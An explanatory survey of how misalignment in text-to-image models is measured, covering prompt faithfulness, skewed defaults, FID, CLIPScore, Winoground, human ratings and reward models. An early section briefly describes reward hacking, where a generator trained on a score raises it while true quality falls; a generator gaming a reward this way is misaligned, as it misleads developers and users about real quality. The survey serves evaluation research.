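# Evaluating misalignment in text-to-image and other multimodal generative models

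## What misalignment means in an image generator, and why it is hard to measure

A text-to-image model turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Related models produce video, sound, or text and images together. In September 2026, OpenAI put the output of its image models at more than 3 billion pictures a week, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026).

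Misalignment in an image generator is any systematic gap between what it produces and what its users, its developers or the people affected intended or would accept. The gap is hard to measure because a prompt has no single right answer to compare the output with. Thousands of different pictures would satisfy a request for a dog in a garden. People can judge the pictures, but this is slow and expensive, and they disagree. Evaluators therefore rely on proxy metrics, which are computable scores used in place of the quality they care about.

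### From prompt to picture

An image generator takes a prompt and a seed, a number that fixes the random start of the process. Many generators are diffusion models, which start with pure noise determined by the seed and remove it step by step. A new seed gives a new image for the same prompt. The model thus defines a probability distribution over images for each prompt, written p(image | prompt), and each generation draws one sample from it.

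The random seed can determine whether an image matches its prompt. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model, for four objects of one kind in various settings. They made 480 images with each of five seeds and had a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text, count the objects. The best seed gave the right number 41.0% of the time and the worst 28.3%. For kinds of object not used in that comparison, the best and worst seeds were right 38.3% and 17.5% of the time. Each seed tends to put objects in the same parts of the frame, and some layouts leave more room for four objects than others. An evaluator who tests a model like this with one seed could overestimate or underestimate its accuracy by several percentage points.

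Commercial systems often use a language model to rewrite the prompt, a step that users do not see. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The rewritten version puts the scarf on the otter, describes both animals as cute and friendly, and adds a "warm, heartwarming style" that the user never mentioned. Google's Imagen rewrites prompts by default, according to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, and each picture in a request can get its own rewrite. A raccoon "wearing formal clothes" wears a tuxedo in one rewrite and a suit with a black jacket in the next. The interface returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt was shorter than 30 words.

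For anyone testing the whole system, the distribution is then a mixture over rewrites:

p(image | prompt) = Σ p(rewrite | prompt) × p(image | rewrite)

Using the same seed no longer guarantees the same picture, because the rewritten prompt can vary too. A skew in the output may come from the rewriter, the image model or both. OpenAI also describes filters on prompts and images in ChatGPT Images 2.5, so an outside tester sees only what has passed them. Audits of the automatic judges have since measured how much rewriting changes scores.

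### Four kinds of misalignment

The simplest kind of misalignment is an image that doesn't match the prompt, such as one showing three coins when the user asked for four. The degree to which an image matches its prompt is usually called prompt faithfulness.

A model can also follow every prompt and still have skewed defaults, meaning the details it tends to fill in when the prompt doesn't specify them. If "a photo of a doctor" produces a man 95 times out of 100, each picture matches the prompt, and the skew shows only across the whole set.

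Other images are misaligned because they break a norm or harm someone. A picture that puts a private person's face on a naked body may match its prompt exactly, and that match is part of the harm. Its acceptability depends on the person pictured rather than the user.

The last kind, reward hacking, can arise when developers train a generator to raise a score. The score may go up while the quality it is meant to measure goes down. For example, if the score happens to be higher for vivid colours, the trained model may make every scene garish. Researchers have studied this directly in experiments since 2023.

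These kinds of misalignment require different evidence. One image is enough to show that a model drew three coins when the prompt asked for four. One image is often enough to identify a harmful picture too, though the viewer may need to know who the person in it is and whether they consented. Detecting a skewed default takes many images, because a model that drew men and women equally often would still produce a male doctor half the time. It would produce ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. Detecting reward hacking requires not only many images from before and after training, but also a second judgement of quality that does not depend on the suspect score.

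*A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hartwig, Engel and colleagues) similarly separates metrics that judge a single image from metrics that compare the distribution of generated images with a target distribution. The target is hard to choose when measuring a model's defaults, meaning what it shows when the prompt leaves a detail open. If 95% of a model's pictures of doctors show men, that share is higher than an even split, higher than the share of men in the profession in most countries, and probably higher than most users would want. But the size of the error depends on which of these is the target, and there is no statistical way to choose one.

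### How many images a test needs

A failure rate measured per image understates how often users see a failure when an interface returns several images at once, as Imagen does with four by default. If a generator fails on 2% of images and failures are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.98⁴, or about 0.922, so about 8% of sets contain at least one failure. In practice, failures cluster on hard prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the right count for 75.0% of Li and colleagues' test prompts with two objects and for 16.7% of those with six. With clustering, the share of sets containing a failure is between 2% and 8%, and users who write hard prompts see most of the failures.

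Suppose a tester checks 100 images and finds no failures. A generator with a true failure rate of 3% would pass that test about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. At 95% confidence, the result therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of images, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no failures. At that rate, a generator producing 3 billion images a week would still produce 3 million failures a week.

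Both calculations assume that the tested images resemble the ones people will later make. A hundred harmless images from everyday prompts set no upper bound on how often the generator will produce harmful ones when someone is trying to get them.

### From an idea to a number

Counting failures requires a definition of failure, and defining it is much of the difficulty. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social science measurement. Like democracy, which political scientists try to measure, fairness and reasoning skill are abstract, disputed in meaning and impossible to observe directly. The paper adapts a four-level framework from political science and illustrates it with text that demeans social groups. The framework applies to "a faithful image" as follows.

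The *background concept* is everything people might mean by "alignment" in an image generator. Some mean that the image contains everything the prompt names, others that it also adds nothing else, and others that it matches the picture the user had in mind.

The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition chosen from that range and tied to things an observer could check. For the prompt "a purple dog lying across a flower bed", the definition might list four atoms, or checkable parts: a dog, its purple colour, a flower bed, and the dog lying across it. The definition must also state how to combine the atoms into a score. An image of a brown dog lying across a flower bed scores 75% if the rule averages the atoms and zero if it requires all of them.

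The *measurement instruments* are the means of checking, such as trained annotators with written guidelines or a VLM with a list of yes-or-no questions, together with the calculation that turns the answers into a score.

The *measurements* are the numbers an evaluator gets by applying the instruments to a set of images. To generalize beyond that set, the evaluator has to specify the population, such as ordinary use or deliberate attempts at misuse, and how the sample represents it. This is difficult for an unreleased system because there are no real requests to sample. Old logs are a poor substitute, since what users type depends on what the previous picture looked like.

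Most of the benefit comes from separating the definition from the instrument. If one team reports that a model is 90% faithful and another reports 60%, they may have used different combining rules, which is a disagreement about the concept, or one of their judge models may be poor, which is a technical fault. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, which makes the two disputes impossible to tell apart. Skipping the definition also shuts out people who could debate it but not the code, such as members of the groups a model depicts. The otter's scarf shows how easily this step is skipped. A judge that compares the picture with the rewritten prompt checks for a scarf on the otter, but a user who imagined the cat in the scarf would call the same picture wrong, and improving the judge would not resolve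 that disagreement.

They consider the objection that researchers already check their instruments against labelled data, and reply that this tests only one narrow form of validity and that common labels may never have been validated themselves. That seems right, although the framework is more clearly worth the effort for harm or stereotyping than for counting coins, where the definition takes a minute to write. They also concede that it will often expose faults in an evaluation without repairing them. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tries to make the neglected step easier by using AI to help turn a broad concept into a "concept spec", a structured definition made of patterns with slots to fill. For faithfulness, a pattern might be "object has colour", with one slot for the object and one for the colour.

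### Reliability, validity, agreement and AUROC

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difference with a person's height. Each reading with a ruler equals the true height plus some error, and if the errors are random, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their heights, men more so, and collecting more profiles does not remove that error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the same distinction between random and systematic error in its discussion of language models as judges. If a judge model overlooks small objects, having it score more images will not correct the error.

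Test–retest reliability, which means getting the same result when the same thing is measured again, is the form of reliability that matters most for automatic scores. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, ran two checks of this kind. In the first, they generated pictures for 1,000 captions with four open models and three seeds. Under CLIPScore, which compares the CLIP model's encodings of the image and text, the bottom two models swapped places on one seed. Under DSGScore, which has a vision-language model answer questions drawn from the prompt, the middle two did. Zhang and Wan attribute the swaps to the metrics, but a new seed produces new pictures, and nearly tied models will sometimes swap under any score.

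They also ran a cleaner check, adding 1 to each pixel value on its scale of 0 to 255, a change nobody can see. One image's DSGScore moved by 50 points out of 100. CLIPScore moved by 0.74 on average, more than the 0.63 gap between the best and worst of the four models on the same seed. Ups and downs may partly cancel over 1,000 images, so a ranking of the models can still hold, but a single image's score is much less reliable.

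Validity has no single test. Wallach and colleagues list seven lenses, each a different source of evidence, applied here to a faithfulness score:

| Lens | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable? | A picture without a dog should not score well for "a purple dog" |
| Content | Does the definition cover the concept, and the instrument the definition? | Colours, counts and positions matter as well as objects |
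| Convergent | Do the scores match those of validated instruments? | Careful human ratings of the same images |
| Discriminant | Do the scores stay apart from measures of other things? | Prettier images should not count as more faithful |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts outside the definition? | Users retry less often after a high-scoring image |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what people already know? | Six objects are harder to draw correctly than two |
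| Consequential | What follows from using the score? | Developers may start training models to raise it |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree. A score can also do well on one kind of validity for a bad reason. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, compared four automatic faithfulness metrics and found that the three built on question answering correlated strongly with one another. This may reflect shared mistakes rather than convergent validity, because all three use a language model to break up the prompt and a VLM to check the picture. On captions from a standard photo collection, one of the three gave real photographs 83.0 and one generator's pictures 85.3, which is odd because the captions describe the photographs. Ross and colleagues suggest that real scenes may be more crowded and harder for the metric to process.

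Human judgement usually serves as the reference, so it needs checking too. One check is agreement between annotators, which is how often different people give the same answer about the same image. Raw percentages overstate it because some answers match by chance. If two annotators each answer "yes" for 90% of images without looking, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible. In this example, a raw agreement of 91% would score 0.5 because it is halfway from 82% to 100%. Low agreement can come from careless work or from a question with two fair readings, as with the scarf. A bad guideline can also lead everyone to the same wrong answer, so high agreement doesn't prove that the answers are valid.

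AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates correct images from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. If three correct images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

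AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right. It also does not depend on how common failures are, which can mislead anyone looking for rare ones. For example, if a detector catches 90% of bad images and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, then among 1,000 images with a 2% failure rate it flags 18 of the 20 bad images and 98 good ones, so more than four in five of its alarms are false.

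## The first automatic scores, 2016 to 2022

The first widely used automatic scores measured how realistic and how varied a generator's images were. They did not measure whether images matched prompts, because few generators of the time accepted prompts. Most generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A typical GAN learned from one collection of photographs, such as faces or bedrooms, and was meant to produce new pictures that could have belonged to it. GANs often produced the same few kinds of image over and over, a failure called mode collapse, so a useful score had to reflect variety as well as realism.

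### The Inception Score

In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the Inception Score as an alternative to human annotators. They had paid people to tell generated images from real ones and found that the results depended on how they set up the task. Annotators who got feedback on their mistakes became better at spotting flaws, which made the same generator look worse.

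The score uses Inception, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For each image x, Inception assigns a probability to each class y, written p(y | x). If the image shows a clear object, one class should get most of the probability. The average of these probabilities over all generated images is p(y), the overall mix of classes, which should be broad if the images are varied. The score combines the two:

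IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. If a generator draws ten kinds of object equally often and Inception recognizes each with certainty, Inception assigns each image's full probability to a class that makes up a tenth of the overall distribution, so the divergence is log 10 and the score is 10. A generator scores 1 if it draws only perfect pictures of one class, or if it draws only blurs and Inception gives every blur the same probabilities. The highest possible score is 1,000, the number of classes Inception recognizes. Salimans and colleagues reported that the score correlated well with human judgement, and advised using about 50,000 images because variety is hard to measure from a small sample.

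The Inception Score does not compare generated images with real ones, so a generator that repeated one perfect picture of each ImageNet class would get the maximum score. The classes also fit many subjects poorly. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) points out that photographs of house numbers score low because ImageNet has hardly any classes for numbers. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) summarizes another criticism, that small changes to the Inception network's weights change the score even when its classification accuracy barely changes.

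### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, brought real images into the comparison. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses Inception's internal description of an image, a list of 2,048 numbers called features, instead of its final choice of class. An evaluator computes the features of the real images and of 50,000 generated ones. For each set, the evaluator then works out the mean of the features and their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. FID treats both sets as Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distributions and measures the distance between them:

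FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the real images, m₂ and C₂ are those of the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and the score is zero only when the means and covariances match.

The formula is easier to read with a single feature. The covariances are then just the squared standard deviations, s₁² and s₂², and the second term becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂, which equals (s₁ − s₂)². So in one dimension:

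FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

Suppose the feature is brightness, and the real photographs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. One generator's images have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an FID of 0 + 4 = 4. A second generator's images have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives 4 + 0 = 4. Both generators have the same FID, although the first has too little variety and the second makes its pictures too bright. If half of a third generator's images have a brightness of 7 and half have a brightness of 13, their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 3. Its FID is 0, the best possible score, even though most real photographs lie between those two values.

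Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities' faces with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and stray black and white pixels, and by replacing some of the faces with unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in all six tests, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

FID remained the standard when text-to-image models arrived, but its formula does not include the prompt. If a model makes 30,000 images for 30,000 captions and someone shuffles them so that every image is paired with the wrong caption, FID does not change, because the set of images still has the same mean and covariance. FID also does not penalize copying, since a generator that reproduced the real photographs would have an FID close to zero.

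### Precision and recall

FID also can't show whether a poor result comes from unrealistic images or from too little variety. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to split the comparison into two numbers. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler version, in which precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones.

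To estimate precision, an evaluator computes features for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. The evaluator then draws a sphere in feature space around each real image that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. The spheres approximate the region where realistic images lie, and precision is the share of generated images inside at least one of them. Recall uses the same procedure with the two sets swapped. In the brightness example, the generator with too little variety would have high precision and low recall.

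Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that draws faces. Two versions had almost equal FIDs, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all broken. Precision was much lower for the broken faces. BigGAN, another GAN, had a good FID for both lemons and broccoli despite very low recall, meaning that it missed much of the variation in the real photographs. Real pictures of lemons differ little from one another, so missing some of that variation adds little to the FID.

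### FID against human judgement

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared FID with human judgements of realism for 41 generators, each trained on one of four image collections: small pictures of common objects, ImageNet, bedrooms or faces. More than 1,000 paid participants saw one image at a time and said whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers in total. The study counted a model's images as more realistic the more often participants were wrong about them.

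Diffusion models fooled people most on three of the four collections and did about as well as GANs on faces. On bedrooms, people's error rate was 39% for the best diffusion model and 22% for the best GAN. Even so, GANs often had the better FID. Except on the small pictures, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with human error.

Stein and colleagues blamed Inception for the disagreement between FID and human judgement. When they mapped which parts of a picture affected FID most, the important regions in photographs of people were usually outside the face. Replacing Inception's features with those of DINOv2, a newer network that learns from images without labels, made the distance consistent with human judgement. The resulting score is usually called FD-DINOv2. They also tested and rejected the explanation that FID differs from human judgement because it reflects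 variety, which people cannot judge from single images. For example, a GAN called GigaGAN was further from the variety of the training images than most of the diffusion models, yet had a better FID. None of these generators worked from free-form prompts, so the study is only about realism.

In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) compared Google's Muse, a text-to-image model that refines an image in steps, with a copy that they stopped early to make its images worse. Three raters looked at a pair of images for each of 1,633 prompts, both made with the same seed, and chose the one that looked better.

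| Measure | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won with raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

The raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, but FID gave the opposite result. FID was also wrong when Jayasumana and colleagues corrupted Muse's images by replacing a random fifth of the codes that a decoder turns into each picture. The images were visibly worse, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. These tests show that FID can get an obvious case wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens.

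CMMD is the replacement they proposed. It takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with their captions, and compares the two sets using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

In this formula, x and x′ are real images, y and y′ are generated ones, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the features become more different. If the two sets have the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero. CMMD multiplies this by 1,000 to make the numbers readable. It does not assume that the features are Gaussian, and it gives steady results with small samples, whereas FID needed more than 20,000 images in the CMMD paper's test. Like FID, it would not change if someone shuffled the prompts.

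The two studies disagree about what is wrong with FID. Jayasumana and colleagues blame the Gaussian assumption as well as Inception. They showed that four clusters of points can move far apart while the overall mean and covariance stay fixed, which leaves the Fréchet distance at zero. Stein and colleagues accept that this can happen in principle but found that it mattered little in practice, because Fréchet and kernel-based distances ranked their generators almost identically when the features were the same. The Muse results fit Stein and colleagues' view, because KID (Kernel Inception Distance), which drops the Gaussian assumption but keeps Inception's features, still gave the worse images better scores.

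*The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) argues that better features are not enough. In its examples, FD-DINOv2 gives one model a better score although another does better on both realism and coverage, as measured by Chamfer distance, which depends on how far each real or generated image is from its nearest neighbour in the other set. These examples only compare metrics with each other, and some of the gaps are small. In one, the coverage scores were 53.91 and 54.09.

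FID rankings also differed from human rankings in other text-to-image studies. *SDXL* (2023) reported that its new model, a successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, had the worst FID of the three, although people clearly preferred its images. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a model called CogView2 had the best FID, but human raters placed it third for realism and put Stable Diffusion first. Part of the reason may be that the real images used in these tests usually come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while users may prefer a picture because it doesn't look like a snapshot.

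### Realism scores in 2025 and 2026

FID is still used despite this criticism, and *CADMA* (November 2026) calls it the dominant benchmark in image generation. But researchers now tend to report it alongside other scores. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) reports FID, CMMD, a CLIP-based score and ImageReward, a model trained to predict what people prefer. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports FID, the Inception Score, precision, recall and a Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. The same formula is now also used for other media, for instance in the Fréchet Video Distance.

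Switching to newer features has made some scores less independent of the generators they evaluate, because some generators now use the same networks. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) compares a new sampling method with its rivals in nine settings. The new method had the best FD-DINOv2 in all nine and the best CMMD in eight. In the remaining setting, two rivals had a better CMMD. That setting used SeFi-Image, a generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so the paper treats CMMD as the more independent check for that model. Some developers also train generators directly to reduce a Fréchet distance, as *AdvFD* (2026) describes, which makes a low distance weaker evidence of good images.

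### CLIP and CLIPScore

None of the realism scores measures whether an image matches its prompt. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, offered a way to do so. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of captioned images, pushing each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

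*CLIPScore* (2021) turned this into a score:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max( cosine similarity, 0 )

CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and a text, multiplied by 2.5, with negative similarities counted as zero. A similarity of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. The factor of 2.5 stretches the scale without changing any ranking. Some papers leave it out or multiply by 100, so their scores are not directly comparable.

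Researchers designed CLIPScore to judge image captions. Earlier caption metrics mostly counted the words a new caption shared with human-written captions for the same photograph, whereas CLIPScore needed only the image and the new caption. Researchers working on text-to-image models could use it in reverse, by keeping the text fixed and scoring different images. This worked for any prompt, even one for which no real photograph existed. CLIPScore also measured whether images matched their prompts, which FID does not. Giving every image the wrong prompt would make the average CLIPScore fall sharply. It became common to report FID for realism and a CLIP score for faithfulness to the prompt, usually on COCO captions.

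Early comparisons with human judgement were mixed. *TeTIm-Eval* (2022) used 300 image-text pairs. It showed people a caption with a real and a generated image, and found that their accuracy was consistent with the models' CLIP scores. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation* found that a higher CLIPScore did not necessarily mean a better match. Stable Diffusion's images already scored in the same range as real photographs paired with their own captions, so the score had little room to rise as models improved. SDXL's CLIP scores were only slightly higher than those of its predecessors, although people clearly preferred it.

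### The same words in a different order

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, tested whether CLIP and similar models use the order of words or only the words themselves. Each of their 400 examples has two images and two captions made of exactly the same words. In one, a lightbulb surrounds some plants in the first image, and some plants surround a lightbulb in the second. The model scores all four combinations of image and caption, and there are three ways to mark the result:

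- The *text score* counts an example as correct if, for each image, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one.
- The *image score* requires that, for each caption, the right image scores higher than the wrong one.
- The *group score* requires both.

Random scores would pass the text test 25% of the time, the image test 25% of the time and the group test about 17% of the time. Thrush and colleagues tested CLIP and eleven other models. None did much better than chance, and many did worse. Crowd workers, who saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched, did well on every kind of example.

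Winoground is small, and some of its examples are difficult for reasons other than word order. According to an analysis cited in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning about the image and text, and 12.5% have unusual wording. A model that handles word order correctly could still fail on the caption "it starts with Z and ends with A", which describes a picture of a zebra.

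Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a larger and simpler test from labelled photographs, with more than 50,000 cases. A model might have to choose between the captions "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Random guessing would score 50%. CLIP chose correctly in 56% of cases about position, 61% of cases about actions, and 62% of cases where the wrong caption swapped the attributes of two objects, for example by turning a crouched cat and an open door into an open cat and a crouched door.

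Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that these models often treat a caption as a bag of words, registering which words occur but making little use of their order. They attributed this to training, in which CLIP learns to pick out an image's caption from a batch of mostly unrelated ones. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, CLIP can find it from those two words without learning that the horse is eating the grass. To test this idea, the researchers shuffled the words in every caption of two standard collections and had models match images with captions. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original word order.

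The problem is not inherent in every model that links images and text. BLIP, another model in the study, scored 88% on swapped attributes, but it too was close to chance on actions. CLIP improved considerably after further training with harder alternatives, including the correct caption with its words rearranged.

CLIPScore therefore measures faithfulness best on the simplest part of a prompt. It can usually detect whether a picture contains a cube and a sphere, but is much less reliable on whether the red one is the cube. Some generators may have the same weakness because they use CLIP's text encoder to encode the prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest this as a reason they struggle with relations between objects. If so, CLIPScore is least able to detect the errors that these generators are most likely to make. Later benchmarks gave CLIP narrower tasks, such as identifying the colour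 of a single object in GenEval.

### Why these scores are still useful

One reason to keep using these scores is that they are quick to compute. In Jayasumana and colleagues' timings, computing a Fréchet distance for 30,000 images took about seven seconds, and computing the distance behind CMMD took less than a tenth of a second. At the speed they report, extracting CLIP features from that many images would take about two more seconds. Generating the images takes far longer. A developer can therefore compute these scores throughout training, when paying human raters at every step would be impractical.

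These scores are also reproducible. Anyone with the same images and the same frozen network can recompute a score years later, which is not true of a panel of raters or of a commercial judge model that its owner may update or withdraw. This holds only if everyone prepares the images in the same way. Resizing or compressing them differently can change FID noticeably, and Zhang and Wan altered CLIPScore with an invisible change to pixel values.

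The best reason to keep FID-type scores is that they compare whole sets of images, so they can reflect a lack of variety that a judge looking at one image at a time would miss. Stein and colleagues' study shows this with DiT, a diffusion model with a setting called guidance that pushes each image towards the requested class. Strong guidance made the images look more realistic to people but also more alike. In terms of effective variety, 100 images of one ImageNet class were equivalent to about 14 distinct images without strong guidance and fewer than 6 with it, compared with 16 for real photographs. FD-DINOv2 was worse for the strongly guided images, even though people found them more realistic.

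## Human ratings, preference models and public arenas, from 2022

FID and CLIP scores often didn't match people's judgments of which generator was better, so from 2022 developers increasingly asked people directly. The simplest method is a side-by-side comparison, in which a rater sees two models' images for the same prompt and picks one. Researchers later collected hundreds of thousands of these choices and trained models to predict them, and public sites began using such choices to rank generators.

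### Side-by-side comparisons on harder prompts

COCO captions mostly describe everyday scenes, which several models could already draw. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's Imagen and DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts in 11 categories. The prompts specify unusual colours, exact counts, positions and written text, and some contain rare or misspelled words. Raters compared eight images from each of two models on image quality and on match with the prompt, and could prefer either set or neither each time. They preferred Imagen to four other models, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, on both.

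Saharia and colleagues also tested Imagen with two text encoders, CLIP's and a large language model's. The two versions did about equally well on COCO, but on DrawBench raters preferred the images made with the language model's encoder.

*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) introduced another Google model, Parti, along with *PartiPrompts*, a larger set of about 1,600 prompts. Each prompt has one of 12 category labels, such as animals or world knowledge, and one of 11 challenge labels, such as quantity or perspective. The prompts range from "a rabbit" to a full description of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Five raters judged each pair of images, and the majority vote determined the result.

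One baseline in Parti's evaluation was a search system that returned the closest real picture from Parti's training data. On COCO captions, Parti's image won 55.2% of comparisons for matching the prompt but only 45.2% for realism. On PartiPrompts, it won 75.9% for matching the prompt and 63.2% for realism, because the search found no fitting picture for many of these prompts.

The two Google teams showed raters different kinds of samples. Imagen's raters saw random outputs, while Parti's saw the best of 16 images per prompt, as picked by a separate model, so Parti's wins depend on both the generator and the model that picked. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) changed the procedure again. It used 128 of the PartiPrompts, left out the easiest category, and made raters choose one image, with no ties allowed. Each prompt came up about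 four times per question, which gives roughly 512 choices for each question. Even if all of those choices were independent, chance alone could move the result for two equally preferred models about four percentage points either way.

### How reliable the ratings were

Mayu Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers for *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*. Seventeen had no human evaluation. Of the other 20, only four gave the number of ratings per image, three gave the raters' pay, and none reported how much the raters agreed. Many papers had people judge fewer than 100 images per model.

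Otani and colleagues then tested how much such details matter. They measured agreement between raters using Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With conventional labels on a five-point scale, alpha was 0.18 for realism and 0.07 for the match with the prompt. More specific wording, such as asking whether the image looked AI-generated or real, raised these to 0.39 and 0.26.

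The choice of raters changed the scores. Raters who had passed only basic checks on age and experience took 12 seconds per task and gave Stable Diffusion's images an average realism of 3.81 out of 5. Raters with "Master" status on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, took 25 seconds and gave the same images 2.65. A realism score is therefore almost impossible to compare with another paper's if the raters are not described.

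The ranking of four models was also unstable with fewer than about 100 prompts when the team repeatedly drew random subsets from 1,000 captions. Elsewhere, the paper recommends more than 500 prompts, but DrawBench has only 200. Raters also agreed much less on DrawBench images, with an alpha of 0.13 for realism and 0.19 for how well the image matched the prompt, compared with 0.41 and 0.48 on COCO. Prompts hard enough to separate models may also produce images that are difficult to judge.

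Otani and colleagues collected 15,000 ratings on COCO in 30 hours at five cents each, or $750 before any fees, so cost is not a good reason to run a small test.

Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) ran 26 models through the same tests in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* to address the lack of common standards. Their benchmark, HEIM, covers 12 aspects: alignment with the text, image quality, aesthetics, originality, reasoning, knowledge, bias, toxicity, fairness, robustness, multilinguality and efficiency. It uses 62 sets of prompts, and at least five people judged each image in the human evaluation.

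No model was best at everything. Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on artistic images, beat another randomly chosen model about 84% of the time on aesthetics but only 8% on realism. DALL-E 2 had the best alignment with English prompts, at 4.4 out of 5, but its score fell by 2.6 points when the prompts were in Hindi.

HEIM also compared automatic scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.42 between CLIPScore and rated alignment, 0.59 between FID and rated realism, and 0.39 between an automatic aesthetics score and rated aesthetics. Lee and colleagues describe these correlations as weak overall. Even at 0.59, FID accounts for only about a third of the variation in rated realism.

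### From choices to a reward model

If existing scores do not match human judgement, one remedy is to train a new score on human judgements. A reward model learns to predict which output people prefer. It takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two of these numbers into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

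Suppose a reward model gives image A a score of 2 and image B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picks B. The gradient on the two scores is proportional to the prediction error, so it is 2.7 times as large when the person picks B. After many thousands of pairs, images that people tend to choose have higher scores.

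This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so a reward of 7 can be interpreted only by comparing it with another image's reward.

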